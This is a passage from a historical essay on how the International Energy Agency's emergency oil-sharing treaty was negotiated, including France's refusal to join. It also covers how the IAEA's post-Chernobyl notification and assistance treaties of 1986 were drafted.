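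The founders chose these numbers so that neither the United States nor the European Communities could pass or block an ordinary decision alone. This balance was not fully maintained. By 1992 the Communities had twelve of the 23 votes by country, so the other eleven could no longer reach half without them.

The IEA's founders gave up their vetoes mainly over how to carry out commitments they had already made. Members decide by majority vote on the agency's management, budget and procedures, and on how to apply duties already in the treaty. New obligations and amendments need unanimity, although a member can abstain without blocking them.

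They used a different rule for starting the emergency measures. If the secretariat finds that a shortage has reached the level set in the treaty, the measures go ahead unless the governing board votes to stop them. For a general shortage, stopping them takes roughly three-quarters of the members, who must also hold 60 per cent of the voting weights. When only one country was short of oil, all but two of the members originally had to vote to stop the measures, so an embargoed country needed only two allies to keep receiving oil. Under the OECD's scheme of 1972, a single government could have prevented any sharing.

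The governing board has hardly ever counted votes. The chairman proposes a conclusion, and it stands if nobody objects seriously enough. Scott argues that the voting rules matter anyway, because a minority that knows it would lose tends to compromise. This is plausible, and the rules clearly mattered at least once. When the board adopted its emergency manual in May 1976, Italy voted against one paragraph of the decision, and the paragraph passed, though Italy could have blocked it if the rules had required unanimity.

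### How the emergency sharing system works

The emergency sharing system is the set of treaty rules on oil stocks, demand cuts and the allocation of oil in a shortage. The treaty originally required each member to hold enough in reserve to keep up its consumption for at least 60 days with no net oil imports. It also provided for an increase to 90 days, which the governing board adopted in November 1976. A country can meet part of the requirement with spare oil production or with the ability to switch to other fuels.

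The size of the shortage determines what happens next. The starting figure is consumption over a recent four-quarter period, called the base period.

- If the group's supplies fall by at least 7 per cent of that consumption, every member must cut its consumption by 7 per cent and the members share the available oil.
- If they fall by at least 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent.
- If one member loses more than 7 per cent while the group as a whole does not, that member absorbs the first 7 per cent and the others supply the rest.

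The treaty then sets each country's share in four steps. The first is to calculate the country's permissible consumption, which is what it may use after the required cut. The second is to calculate the group's shortfall, which is the permissible consumption of all the members minus the oil they have. Third, each country must cover part of that shortfall from its reserves, in proportion to the reserves it is supposed to hold. Fourth, this amount is subtracted from the country's permissible consumption to give its "supply right". A country with less oil than its supply right receives the difference, and a country with more gives up the excess.

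Suppose the group has only three members. Country A imports all its oil, country B produces half of what it uses, and country C is a small importer. Producers embargo A and slightly cut exports to B and C, so the group loses 14 per cent of its normal supply. Because the loss exceeds the 12 per cent threshold, all three must cut consumption by 10 per cent.

| Thousand barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
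|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Normal production | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Normal net imports | 400 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Oil available after the cut in exports | 300 | 370 | 190 | 860 |
| Permissible consumption | 360 | 360 | 180 | 900 |
| Taken from reserves | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Supply right | 340 | 350 | 170 | 860 |
| Receives (+) or gives up (−) | +40 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

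The group may consume 900 but has only 860, a shortfall of 40. A normally accounts for half of the group's net imports and therefore half of the required reserves, so it covers half of the shortfall, or 20. Its supply right is 360 minus 20, or 340. It has only 300, so the others must send it 40.

Without the system, A would have lost a quarter of its oil, B 7.5 per cent and C 5 per cent. With it, each country consumes 10 per cent less than normal. B and C consume less than if they had kept their own oil, and they also run down their reserves. Governments had been unwilling to make this sacrifice in 1973. In return, the system turns an embargo against one member into a smaller shortage for all of them, which makes an embargo a poor way to punish one country.

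Suppose the producers hit only A, which loses 58 of its 400. The group has lost 5.8 per cent, too little to trigger the general measures, but A has lost 14.5 per cent. A absorbs the first 7 per cent, or 28, and the others must supply the remaining 30 in proportion to their consumption, so B supplies 20 and C supplies 10. They may find the oil by cutting demand or by using their reserves.

A 60-day reserve can last much longer than 60 days, because the members use it only to fill the gap left after the demand cuts. The three countries in the table must hold 48 million barrels in total. If they drew 40,000 barrels a day, they would take 600 days to use half of that reserve. If they lost a quarter of their oil instead of 14 per cent, the gap would be 150,000 barrels a day and half the reserve would last 160 days. At the halfway point the governing board must decide on further measures, which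 may include deeper cuts in demand.

The formula also discourages cheating to some extent. It uses the reserves a country is supposed to hold, so a country that neglected its stocks gets no extra oil and must cut its consumption further. A country that saves more than the treaty requires still receives its full share.

To limit the effect on outsiders, the founders also declared that the group did not aim to increase its normal share of the world's oil during an emergency, and that members should take account of non-member countries. Members pay the price of comparable commercial sales for the oil they receive, so the system shares out oil without discounting it.

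The measures can start fairly quickly. A committee of senior officials reviews the secretariat's finding within 48 hours and has another 48 hours to report. The governing board must then meet within 48 hours, and it has a further 48 hours to stop or change the measures. If it does neither, members have fifteen days to carry them out. The last deadline falls at most 23 days after the secretariat's finding. If the secretariat fails to act, a member can ask the board to start the measures by an ordinary majority vote.

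### What made the negotiation quick

The negotiating group was small and its members seem to have had similar interests, but this can't fully explain the bargain. The European members of the OECD were also a fairly small group of oil importers, and they failed to share oil in 1973. The timing probably made a difference. During the crisis, each government knew whether it was on the producers' list. In Brussels, governments were negotiating about the next shortage, and none could be sure who would be short of oil.

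The group was also partly self-selected. Governments with doubts stayed outside, so the others did not have to satisfy them before signing. Australia, for example, was concerned about its responsibility to supply petroleum products to nearby countries, and New Zealand's government had not yet decided. Portugal joined only in 1980, although the embargo had targeted it. All the remaining OECD members except Iceland eventually took part, Norway under its own agreement.

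American sponsorship mattered a lot. The United States made the first official proposal, called the conference, offered some of its own oil, and accepted voting rules under which it could not get its way alone. But the Europeans had already suggested working through the OECD, and in the summer of 1973, before the embargo, officials there were discussing a sharing scheme that would include the United States and Canada. Some kind of co-operation would probably have followed without Kissinger, but a binding treaty within a year looks much less likely.

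The founders also drew on those earlier discussions. The 90-day stock level, the formula for sharing a shortage and the advisory group of oil companies all had precedents in the OECD's measures of 1971 and 1972. The founders mainly changed these measures by making the duties binding, extending them beyond Europe and removing the need for a unanimous vote to start sharing. This is good support for the claim that a solution has to exist before a policy window opens.

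The OECD helped the new agency start work more than it helped countries reach agreement. It could provide offices and staff immediately, and its secretary-general welcomed the agency. The officials who stayed on also made it easier to start work because they already knew the treaty and one another, but this can't explain how they had agreed on it. Davignon chaired the governing board for its first two years, and Detlev Rohwedder, who had led the German delegation in Brussels, chaired it for the next two. Scott recalls that the early board meetings were "very much like" those of the Brussels group.

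The negotiators also saved time by leaving difficult details for later, usually with a deadline. The treaty gave the new bodies 30 or 60 days to propose what data governments should supply about oil. It gave the governing board until July 1975 to decide which kinds of reserve would count and when the 90-day level would apply. The founders had agreed on who owed oil to whom, but they set no date for settling the practical procedures for moving it between countries. The treaty said only that these should be decided "promptly". The board adopted them in the emergency manual of May 1976, eighteen months after the signing in November 1974.

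### The embargo was already over

The embargo ended while the IEA's founders were still negotiating in Brussels, months before they signed anything. Paterson and Fleming (2021), in *The International Energy Agency*, call the agency "a creature of crisis", though it did nothing to relieve the shortage that led to its creation. Scott concedes that nobody could realistically have expected "instant action during the crisis itself".

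A sceptic could go further and argue that the shock explains little. If governments signed when oil was flowing again, perhaps they were responding to American pressure, or to a long-term worry about imports they would have had to face anyway. Kissinger had said the problem was older than the war. The OECD's talks in the summer of 1973 also show that officials had seen the weakness of the European scheme before the producers exposed it.

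The crisis continued after the embargo ended because oil remained expensive. At Washington the ministers had devoted much of their communiqué to prices, particularly their effect on trade balances and poor countries. Governments still had a reason to act in November, and they remembered the embargo from only a year before. The shock probably turned a slow technical discussion in Paris into a negotiation among ministers and senior officials, although it no longer threatened anyone's supplies by the time they finished.

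The treaty does not match that continuing problem very well. Its most precise and demanding rules deal with a sudden loss of supply, like the one that had just ended. The members declared that they were "determined" to reduce, over the longer term, the dependence that kept them exposed to high prices, but they left the programme for later. The governing board adopted one in January 1976. Cutting imports would have meant changing energy policy at home whether or not another embargo came. The sharing system was easier to agree to because, apart from the cost of holding reserves, it would require a sacrifice only in another serious shortage.

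## Dealing with a state that refuses to join: France and the IEA

France was the only country at the Washington Energy Conference that refused to go on to the negotiations in Brussels. The others could write a treaty without it, but they wanted to put the new agency inside the OECD, where France had a veto. France allowed the agency to be created by abstaining in November 1974, then spent the next few years promoting a different forum for oil exporters and importers. It did not join the IEA until 1992.

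### Why France refused

On the last day of the conference, Michel Jobert, the French foreign minister, told reporters that he agreed with much of the communiqué but could not accept a programme of action that nobody had clearly defined (*Press conference given by Michel Jobert (Washington, 13 February 1974)*). He said he would readily have supported the programme if it simply continued the OECD's work, but he had tried to find out whether it would and got no explanation.

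He objected more strongly to the follow-up group. He wanted governments to give the work to organizations that did not behave "like a club", and he named the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations. He also wanted a large international conference first, then a smaller meeting to carry out its decisions.

According to a note in the IEA reprint of the communiqué, France did not accept the two points about follow-up, although one of them required the co-ordinating group to prepare a conference of consumers and producers "at the earliest possible opportunity". Both sides said they wanted to talk to the producers. They disagreed mainly about whether the consumers should organize themselves first.

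Jobert also suspected that the United States was using energy for political ends. He had some reason to, since Kissinger hoped the crisis would draw Western countries closer to Washington. The nine members of the European Communities had agreed on a joint mandate before the conference. By Jobert's account, it limited any working groups to technical questions and ruled out using them to prolong the conference. The other eight members accepted the co-ordinating group anyway and became founders of the IEA.

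France also had practical interests at stake. The Arab producers had treated it as a friendly country during the embargo, so it had less to gain from sharing oil than the Netherlands did and risked more by joining a group the producers distrusted. A week before the conference, The Press reported that the French were insisting on the Community's freedom to make its own deals with producers (*Nixons oil talks France adopts tough attitude*, 1974). Jobert had toured the Middle East twice and found governments there uneasy about the conference. When a reporter suggested that he was posturing to please the Arabs, he answered that France had national interests and defended them as best it could.

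### The veto France did not use

Any OECD member outside the agency could have vetoed it, but the founders seriously worried only about France. According to the IEA history, France had stayed out of the negotiations and was both a prominent OECD member and the organization's host country. Most of the others just needed more time.

The founders wrote both the council decision and the treaty assuming that France would abstain. In case it did not, they planned to sign the treaty only after the council had voted.

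A French veto could have kept the agency out of the OECD and forced the founders to redraft, but it could not have stopped sixteen governments from signing a treaty among themselves. A separate agency would also have looked more like the club that Jobert disliked. If the agency was within the OECD, France would receive its annual reports to the council and could join later on terms already written. French officials may well have seen that abstaining would serve them better than a veto.

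The founders did not make large concessions to secure France's abstention. Besides the changes to the agency's name and budget described earlier, some people in the OECD wanted the agency's staff to work under the OECD's secretary-general, and its governing board to appoint only a director whom the secretary-general had proposed. The IEA history does not attribute these ideas to any particular government.

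Under the final OECD decision, however, the founders kept control of both the staff and the choice of director. The staff answer to the agency's own bodies, and the secretary-general must agree to the choice of director but does not make it.

France, Finland and Greece abstained at the council meeting of 15 November 1974, where the French delegate spoke about the position of non-members and the scope of the agency's activities. Australia, Iceland, New Zealand, Norway and Portugal did not abstain, although they were not joining as founders either. The council also instructed the OECD's existing bodies to continue their own work on energy, so countries outside the agency could still discuss the subject there.

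### Making room for other reluctant countries

The founders went further to accommodate Norway, which expected to be a net exporter of oil for a long time. Under an agreement signed on 7 February 1975, Norway would contribute oil in an emergency only "by decision of the Government". It took on the treaty's duties on information, oil companies, long-term policy and relations with producers, and it paid its share of the budget. It received a seat on the governing board and a vote on those subjects.

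Norway thus avoided the treaty's central obligation, to share oil automatically. The board evidently saw a risk that other countries would ask for the same terms, because it endorsed a statement that nobody could cite the agreement with Norway as a precedent.

Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were concerned instead about their neutrality. They made declarations about it when they signed, but accepted every obligation in the treaty. A similar declaration would not have satisfied France in February 1974, because Jobert objected to the group's existence. An arrangement like Norway's might have suited France better by the autumn, but it would have set the precedent that the board feared, and done so for a country that imported most of its oil.

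### The compromise at Martinique

Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president of France in May 1974, and Jobert left the government. Time's *A promising development on the energy front* reported that France had been warming to the co-ordinating group since the election and was quietly taking part in some of its projects, though it still refused to join. On 24 October, three weeks before the OECD vote, Giscard proposed a conference of oil exporters and importers. After the vote, NZPA-Reuter's *New oil agency created* reported that France would go ahead with the conference plan and wanted developing countries to attend too.

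Giscard met President Gerald Ford on the French island of Martinique from 14 to 16 December. Their communiqué, published by the American Presidency Project as *Communique Following Discussions With President Giscard d'Estaing of France* (1974), set out steps to take in order:

- The oil-importing countries would strengthen their co-operation on saving energy, developing other sources and helping one another financially.
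- Once they had made "substantial progress", consumers and producers would hold a preparatory meeting, if possible in March 1975, to settle an agenda and procedures.
- The consumers would then consult intensively to prepare their positions for the full conference.

Ford got what the United States had wanted at Washington, which was for the consumers to organize first, and Giscard got American support for his conference. The consumers would co-operate "within the framework of existing institutions and agreements to which they are a party", wording that let France take part without joining the IEA. A report of a February 1975 conference held by an Italian institute of international affairs (IAI, 1975) called the result a reasonable compromise between American and West European views.

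The IEA's governing board adopted almost the same sequence that month, with the same target date. At its first meeting, in November, it had already agreed to look for "a means of associating France with the Agency's work" before any meeting with the producers. The second volume of the IEA history describes both decisions. The French proposal, which began as an alternative to the American plan, had more or less become its next stage.

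### The Paris conference, 1975–77

The producers had not agreed to this plan. On 6 March 1975, at the end of a summit in Algiers, OPEC's members declared that they would attend a conference only if it covered developing countries' raw materials as well as energy.

The next day the IEA's board agreed in principle on a minimum price, below which members would not let imported oil sell at home. Such a floor protects companies that invest in more expensive energy from a sudden fall in the price of oil. On 20 March the board formally adopted the policy, decided that the consumer countries had made enough progress, and recommended that members accept France's invitation. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on these events quotes Thomas Enders, an assistant secretary of state, who thought the preparatory meeting "more and more likely to result in little precise agreement".

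Ten delegations met in Paris from 7 to 15 April. The European Economic Community, Japan and the United States represented the industrial countries, and Algeria, Brazil, India, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Zaire represented the developing countries. The IEA had wanted to limit the agenda to oil, but the developing countries insisted on discussing wider subjects, and the meeting ended without agreement.

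They tried again from 13 to 16 October, and this time the industrial countries accepted the wider agenda. The final declaration, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 October 1975 from the Permanent Representative of France* (1975), named the planned meeting the Conference on International Economic Co-operation and set the number of participants at 27, eight industrial and nineteen developing. France had no separate seat because the Community represented all nine of its members, but a French ambassador chaired the preparatory meetings.

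The conference would divide its work among four commissions, on energy, raw materials, development and financial affairs. Each would have ten members from developing countries, five from industrial ones and a co-chairman from each side. The IEA and OPEC could send observers, who could speak but not vote.

Separate commissions let the energy experts talk about energy, as the IEA had hoped. But the declaration described the results of the four commissions as "linked", and any delegation could block a decision by objecting. An agreement on oil could therefore depend on progress with debt or commodity prices.

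Ministers opened the conference on 16 December 1975. NZPA-Reuter's *Clash of wills in Paris* described their closing declaration, issued three days later, as a compromise that put off every problem until the commissions began work the following year. ODI's briefing *The Paris Conference on International Economic Co-operation (CIEC)* (August 1976) pointed out that much of the commissions' work duplicated what the United Nations' trade and development conference and the world trade talks were already doing.

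In the talks on oil, the producers regarded the price increase of 1973–74 as settled and wanted to protect it, perhaps by raising the price over time. The industrial countries wanted lower prices and secure supplies, and did not want an agreement that would lock in the current price.

The conference ended in June 1977. The industrial countries promised a billion dollars in special aid for poor countries, and both sides accepted in principle a common fund for commodities. They did not agree on oil prices or on further regular energy consultations. The IEA concluded that it could expect little from the dialogue and turned more towards practical work with developing countries.

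The conference gave the IEA's members an early reason to use their new agency. The agency's staff prepared position papers, helped members co-ordinate what they would say in the energy commission, and briefed all of them after each session. Most members had no seat of their own in Paris, so these briefings were probably valuable.

### France joins

France asked to join the IEA in a letter dated 27 February 1991. The agency's emergency plan for the Gulf War was still in force, although the fighting was nearly over. The board invited France on 24 May, and France became a member in 1992. It had to accept all the board's decisions in force on the day it joined, so it could not renegotiate seventeen years of rules. The board made one concession, agreeing to introduce French gradually as a working language in all the agency's bodies. France also withdrew its 1974 abstention, as Finland and Greece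 did when they joined.

The producer-consumer dialogue revived at the same time. France arranged a conference of producers and consumers in Paris for July 1991, and Vielvoye (1991), in *Watching the World Dialogue in Paris*, reported that the IEA had tentatively agreed to attend. He called this a minor diplomatic coup, because the United States and Britain were "implacably opposed" to such a dialogue and earlier attempts to involve the agency had failed. The agency tentatively agreed within about three weeks of its invitation to France, though the timing may be a coincidence.

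Further ministerial conferences became the International Energy Forum, which has had a permanent secretariat in Riyadh since 2003. Exporters and importers discuss energy at the forum, as Giscard had proposed, but they do not negotiate the price of oil.

### Speed, or contact with the producers

The founders may have been able to act quickly because France stayed out. In Brussels they agreed in about eight months on majority voting and automatic oil sharing, without having to persuade a government that rejected the whole group. Otherwise they might have moved as slowly as the French conference, which opened 418 days after Giscard proposed it and took another year and a half to finish. If they had held the large conference first, as Jobert wanted, they might not have started on oil sharing until 1977.

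But that comparison shows the delay from adopting France's plan, not from admitting France. A conference of 27 participants that also covered debt and raw materials was likely to be slower than talks among oil importers. France was also easier to work with under Giscard than under Jobert. The founders could hardly have waited for France in February 1974, when nobody knew that its government would soon change. By the autumn, though, French participation might have delayed them only a little.

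Leaving France out also did fairly little harm because the scheme could work without it. When France joined, it received six of the hundred votes that the agency distributes by oil consumption, while the United States had 44. An American refusal would have removed the largest consumer, which had also offered to share its own oil. Founders who face a refusal can ask how much of the resources they hope to pool belongs to the refusing state.

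There is also evidence for the other reading, that the agency lost legitimacy and contact with the producers because France stayed out. Time reported that the co-ordinating group had to shelve its own producer conference because Arab governments did not want to risk a confrontation over prices. At its first meeting, the IEA's board asked members to explain to OPEC governments that the agency was "not a counter-OPEC institution", which suggests that many people thought it was one. The agency had no formal contact with OPEC until the preparations for the Paris conference.

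French membership, however, might not have changed this much. The producers were wary of consumers organizing under American leadership, and probably would have been even if France had joined. By staying outside, France remained useful as a go-between. The second volume of the IEA history says that the conference could not easily have taken place in an OPEC or IEA country, and that France was suitable because it belonged to neither group. When the two sides met there, they failed to agree on the price of oil, a disagreement that had little to do with IEA membership.

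The agency's legitimacy among industrial countries does not seem to have suffered for long, since every 1974 OECD member except Iceland eventually joined. Its distance from the producers lasted longer, but Vielvoye's report suggests that by 1991 the main obstacles to dialogue with them were the United States and Britain, both founding members.

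## Drafting two treaties in an existing organization: Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, 94 government delegations met in Vienna and adopted two treaties without a vote. The IEA could be founded without France, but the IAEA's members needed the Soviet Union to take part, because a treaty on warning of accidents would have been of little use without it. The members left out of the treaties the subjects that the Soviet Union and other nuclear countries least wanted to discuss. They could also copy from voluntary guidelines that experts from many of the same countries had finished two years before the accident.

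### From the explosion to the signing

The reactor exploded early on Saturday, 26 April. On Monday morning radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the staff at first looked for a leak in their own reactors. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* puts the delay at nearly three days and reports that it angered many Western governments. The delay mattered because precautions such as keeping cows off contaminated grass work best in the first days.

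In early May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies met in Tokyo and called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, and the IAEA circulated his statement on 20 May. Within a month of the accident, both sides in the Cold War had asked for some kind of agreement.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called for a convention on nuclear safety as a whole. Carlton Stoiber, an American nuclear lawyer who worked on the safety conventions, recalls in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 100* (2018) that the Soviet Union resisted, largely because it expected the debate to turn to the alleged inferiority of its reactors. It had good reason to expect this. The Chernobyl reactor used graphite, which can burn, and had no steel and concrete shell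 to hold in the gases, according to a 1989 article by the lawyer Berthold Moser, reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Hardly any other country had licensed a similar design, and the Soviet Union still had 17 or 18 of these reactors running when Moser wrote.

The IAEA's board met in special session that May and settled for a more limited step, calling a meeting of government experts to urgently draft two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. Watanabe reports that experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks, finishing by mid-August.

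The IAEA's General Conference, in which all 113 members have a seat, then held a special session from 24 to 26 September. Some delegations tried but failed to strengthen the text. Blix said afterwards that he knew of no member that opposed the treaties. Fifty countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, signed at once.

The IAEA's board ordered the drafts, its secretariat had the lawyers and the meeting rooms, and its General Conference adopted the treaties, so nobody had to decide who would convene the talks or whom to invite. The IEA's founders had spent part of 1974 arguing about such questions.

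### What experts had already written

In October 1963, four years after its assistance plan, the IAEA signed an agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to help one another after a radiation accident. It entered into force the following June. In the mid-1960s governments worked on a similar agreement for all IAEA members, but concluded that it was unattainable, according to three IAEA lawyers writing in the 2006 volume. In 1967 the IAEA sent its members model agreements that they could adapt and sign with their neighbours. Several European countries made agreements with one another from 1977 on.

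The accident at Three Mile Island revived the idea of a general treaty. In 1982 the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention on nuclear safety co-operation and emergency assistance, but on 24 February the board asked for an expert study instead. The IAEA lawyers explain that people saw the benefits of a binding treaty but thought it would take time to negotiate, so they preferred to write advisory rules first and perhaps turn them into a treaty later.

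Experts from 31 countries, including the Soviet Union, carried out the study in five days that summer and recommended two sets of guidelines. A second group met for five days in April 1983 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A third group, which also included Soviet experts, met in May 1984 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Each set became the starting point for one of the 1986 treaties.

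Parts of the notification treaty closely follow its guidelines. The guidelines recommended that a country report an actual or possible release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the treaty, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), repeats those words and adds "for another State". Other provisions match the guidelines in substance.

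| Subject | Guidelines, 1985 | Treaty, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | the facility, the nature and time of the accident, its possible development, the release, weather and water conditions, protective measures, monitoring results | the same, plus the known or assumed cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Contact points | each country names them and keeps them available 24 hours a day | each country names them and keeps them available continuously |
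| Confidentiality | countries should keep the information confidential | countries may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Who is covered | neighbouring countries that choose to make an arrangement | all parties, however far apart |
| Sources of an accident | mainly nuclear facilities | also transport, medical and industrial sources, and satellites |

The guidelines also contained a test that the treaty lacks. If a nuclear plant's operator had alerted the local authorities, and the zone covered by the emergency plan extended into a neighbouring country, the authorities there should be told at once. An official could apply that test in minutes. But such zones extend for tens of kilometres, and Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign border. The test would not have required the Soviet Union to warn other countries, so the treaty's drafters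 had a reason not to copy it.

Much of the guidelines deals with how neighbouring countries can plan together before an accident, including joint exercises, compatible radiation measurements and evacuation across a border. The treaty provides only that countries may consider making further arrangements of this kind among themselves.

The 1984 assistance guidelines gave the country asking for help overall control of the operation on its territory, while the helpers' leader kept immediate command of the team. The assistance treaty also leaves direction and control to the requesting country. The drafters seem to have changed the rule on costs. Under the guidelines, the requesting country paid unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Moser reads the treaty as starting from the principle that help is free unless they agree on repayment.

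The guidelines alone had not made much difference. They were at least fifteen months old when the reactor exploded, and Soviet experts had helped write them, yet the Soviet government waited. When a reporter asked what the new treaty would have changed, Blix answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

### What a country must report, and to whom

A country has a duty to notify when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the material has crossed a border or may do so in an amount that could matter for safety in another country. The duty falls on the country where the plant is, or the country with jurisdiction over the activity. Moser explains that for a ship this is normally the country of registration, and for a satellite with a nuclear power source it is the country that launched it.

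The treaty covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites, transport and radioactive sources used in medicine, farming, industry and research. Moser adds that it applies whether the purpose is civil or military. It therefore seems to cover a reactor on a naval submarine, although it does not cover a bomb.

The country must first notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the states that may be physically affected, giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send whatever it knows that could help others limit the harm, and keep adding to it as the emergency develops. It can send all this to the other states directly or through the IAEA, which passes the first notification on to all its members and gives them the later details if they ask.

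Suppose a reactor in country A catches fire while the wind is blowing towards country B. Under the treaty, A must tell B and the IAEA at once, and then send the measurements and forecasts that B needs to decide whether to keep people indoors. If B is a party to the treaty, it can ask for more, and A must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". If the wind is blowing out to sea, and A's experts are confident that nothing harmful will reach another country, A does not have to report the fire.

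The treaty also provides for a country with no nuclear industry whose neighbour has reactors but refuses to join. If that country asks, the IAEA must look into setting up a radiation monitoring system there, so that the country could detect a release itself, much as Sweden did.

### What assistance involves

A country that needs help can ask other countries or the IAEA, whether the accident began on its own territory or abroad. It must specify the kind and amount of help it needs or, if it can't, work this out with the country it asks. That country may refuse, but it must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. The IAEA can send its own experts and equipment, pass the request to others and co-ordinate what they send.

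The help may include treating patients or temporarily housing people in the assisting country. The Los Angeles Times reports that the treaty protects the helpers from arrest, legal proceedings and taxation, and that the requesting country must return borrowed equipment when possible.

Foreign help is likely to come too late for the most urgent work. The technical annex to the 1984 guidelines divides an accident into three phases: early (hours to a day or two), intermediate (days to weeks) and late (months to years). According to the annex, outside assistance will probably be limited in the early phase, so each country needs its own ability to respond. Moser reports that A. O. Adede, a former head of the IAEA's legal department who wrote a book on the two treaties in 1987, used the same three phases.

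The assistance treaty covers a "radiological emergency" as well as a nuclear accident, but Moser complains that nobody defined the term. Read literally, it could include the effects of a nuclear attack, which would be odd in a treaty written under an agency for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. He suggested an amendment to settle the point. The IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes the treaty as applying to an emergency "irrespective of its cause", which is closer to the broad reading.

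### What the drafters left out

The notification treaty does not oblige countries to report an accident involving a nuclear weapon or a weapons test. Article 3 says only that they "may" report accidents outside the treaty's list. India's representative complained about this at the signing, and many other governments had also objected. Moser calls the omission regrettable but explains that the nuclear powers were not prepared to accept international rules on their weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China instead made voluntary pledges, which other governments could not enforce. According to Szasz's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), a note on the treaties, the five promised to apply the treaty to all their nuclear activities. The Los Angeles Times describes a narrower promise, to disclose a weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring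 country.

The threshold for reporting is vague. The treaty does not define "radiological safety significance" by a level of radiation or in any other way, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it qualifies. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet delegation, said the delay in April happened because officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realized that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the same officials might have stayed silent even with the treaty in force, believing they were complying with it. They would probably have been wrong, since the duty begins when a release "may" cross a border and this reactor was burning in the open air. But a foreign government that did not know about the fire could not have used it to show that they had to report.

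The Netherlands suggested a better test, which was for countries to report voluntarily every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, since such a response is easy to recognize. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the reactor, on 27 April. Under this test, they would have had to send a warning at least a day before the alarms at Forsmark. The conference referred this and the other ideas for strengthening the treaty to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

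Stoiber also points to "weasel words" such as "appropriate", which appears six times in the notification treaty and nine times in the assistance treaty. This count makes the treaties look weaker than they are, because several uses in the notification treaty are harmless, such as a promise to send updates "at appropriate intervals". His more serious point is that any country joining the treaties may opt out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice, the two options for disputes that aren't settled within a year.

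The drafters also left out compensation. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to pay, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for deciding liability. The second argument was fairly strong, since the global liability convention of 1963 had only ten parties in 1987 and the Soviet Union was not one of them.

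The two treaties apply only once something has gone wrong, and they set no standards for how safely a country must build or run its reactors. Stoiber recalls that governments with nuclear power programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, did not want international bodies intervening in domestic matters even after an accident.

### The treaties that took longer

Governments returned to liability first. Western Europe had its own liability convention alongside the global one, and victims in a country that belonged to only one could not rely on the other. In March 1987 an IAEA committee decided that the immediate task was to link the two, and governments adopted a joint protocol to do so in 1988. Chernobyl had raised the question of whether a state itself should pay for damage abroad, but the committee left state liability as a possibility for the longer term.

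Governments went further at a conference in September 1997, agreeing that a country could cap an operator's liability, but at no less than about 400 million dollars (Flakus and Johnson, IAEA Bulletin, 1998). They widened the definition of damage to include the cost of restoring the environment, and gave people more time to claim for injuries. They also adopted a separate convention under which countries would contribute to additional compensation. Neither the changes nor the convention was in force by the middle of 1998.

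Work on binding safety rules did not start until the 1990s. Stoiber writes that this changed because Russian resistance weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and because countries without reactors wanted a say in the safety of plants near their borders. The General Conference took the first step slightly before the collapse, in September 1991, when it asked for an outline of a convention. A working group of experts met seven times between May 1992 and early 1994. Governments held a diplomatic conference in June 1994 and began signing the Convention on Nuclear Safety that September. It entered into force in October 1996.

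The experts had far more to argue about than their predecessors in 1986:

- Sweden and other Nordic countries wanted the convention to cover radioactive waste. Others thought that reviewing reactors and waste together would be too difficult and expensive. The group left most waste for a later treaty.
- Some governments wanted to include research reactors, nuclear-powered ships and military reactors. The convention covers only civil power plants on land.
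- Countries organized their nuclear regulators differently and could not agree on the word "independence". They settled for "effective separation" between the regulator and bodies that promote nuclear energy, and did not define it.
- Nobody was sure what to call a safety treaty with no means of enforcement. The French delegation suggested "incentive" convention, since countries would improve their plants to avoid criticism when others reviewed their reports.

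The promised treaty on waste and spent fuel followed in September 1997. Its drafters could reuse the procedural articles of the 1994 convention, but they had to settle whether spent fuel counts as waste, which many countries deny. The treaty entered into force in June 2001, fifteen years after Chernobyl.

### Whether narrow scope explains the speed

Stoiber thinks the narrow focus, lack of enforcement and weak rules on disputes produced "an almost harmless text", which governments therefore adopted quickly. Another explanation is that the disaster was so large that governments had to act. *The International Response*, a chapter in a book on Chernobyl, puts the release at more than 100 million curies and cites a comparison with several dozen Hiroshima bombs.

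Governments tried to make a treaty in this field several times, which allows a rough test.

| Attempt | Subject | Most recent major accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | assistance | none comparable | abandoned; model agreements in 1967 |
| 1982 | safety co-operation and assistance | Three Mile Island, three years earlier | guidelines in 1984 and 1985 |
| May 1986 | notification and assistance | Chernobyl, a few weeks earlier | two treaties in four months |
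| 1986 | nuclear safety as a whole | Chernobyl, a few weeks earlier | no negotiation until the 1990s |
| September 1991 | safety of civil power plants | Chernobyl, five years earlier | treaty in 1994 |

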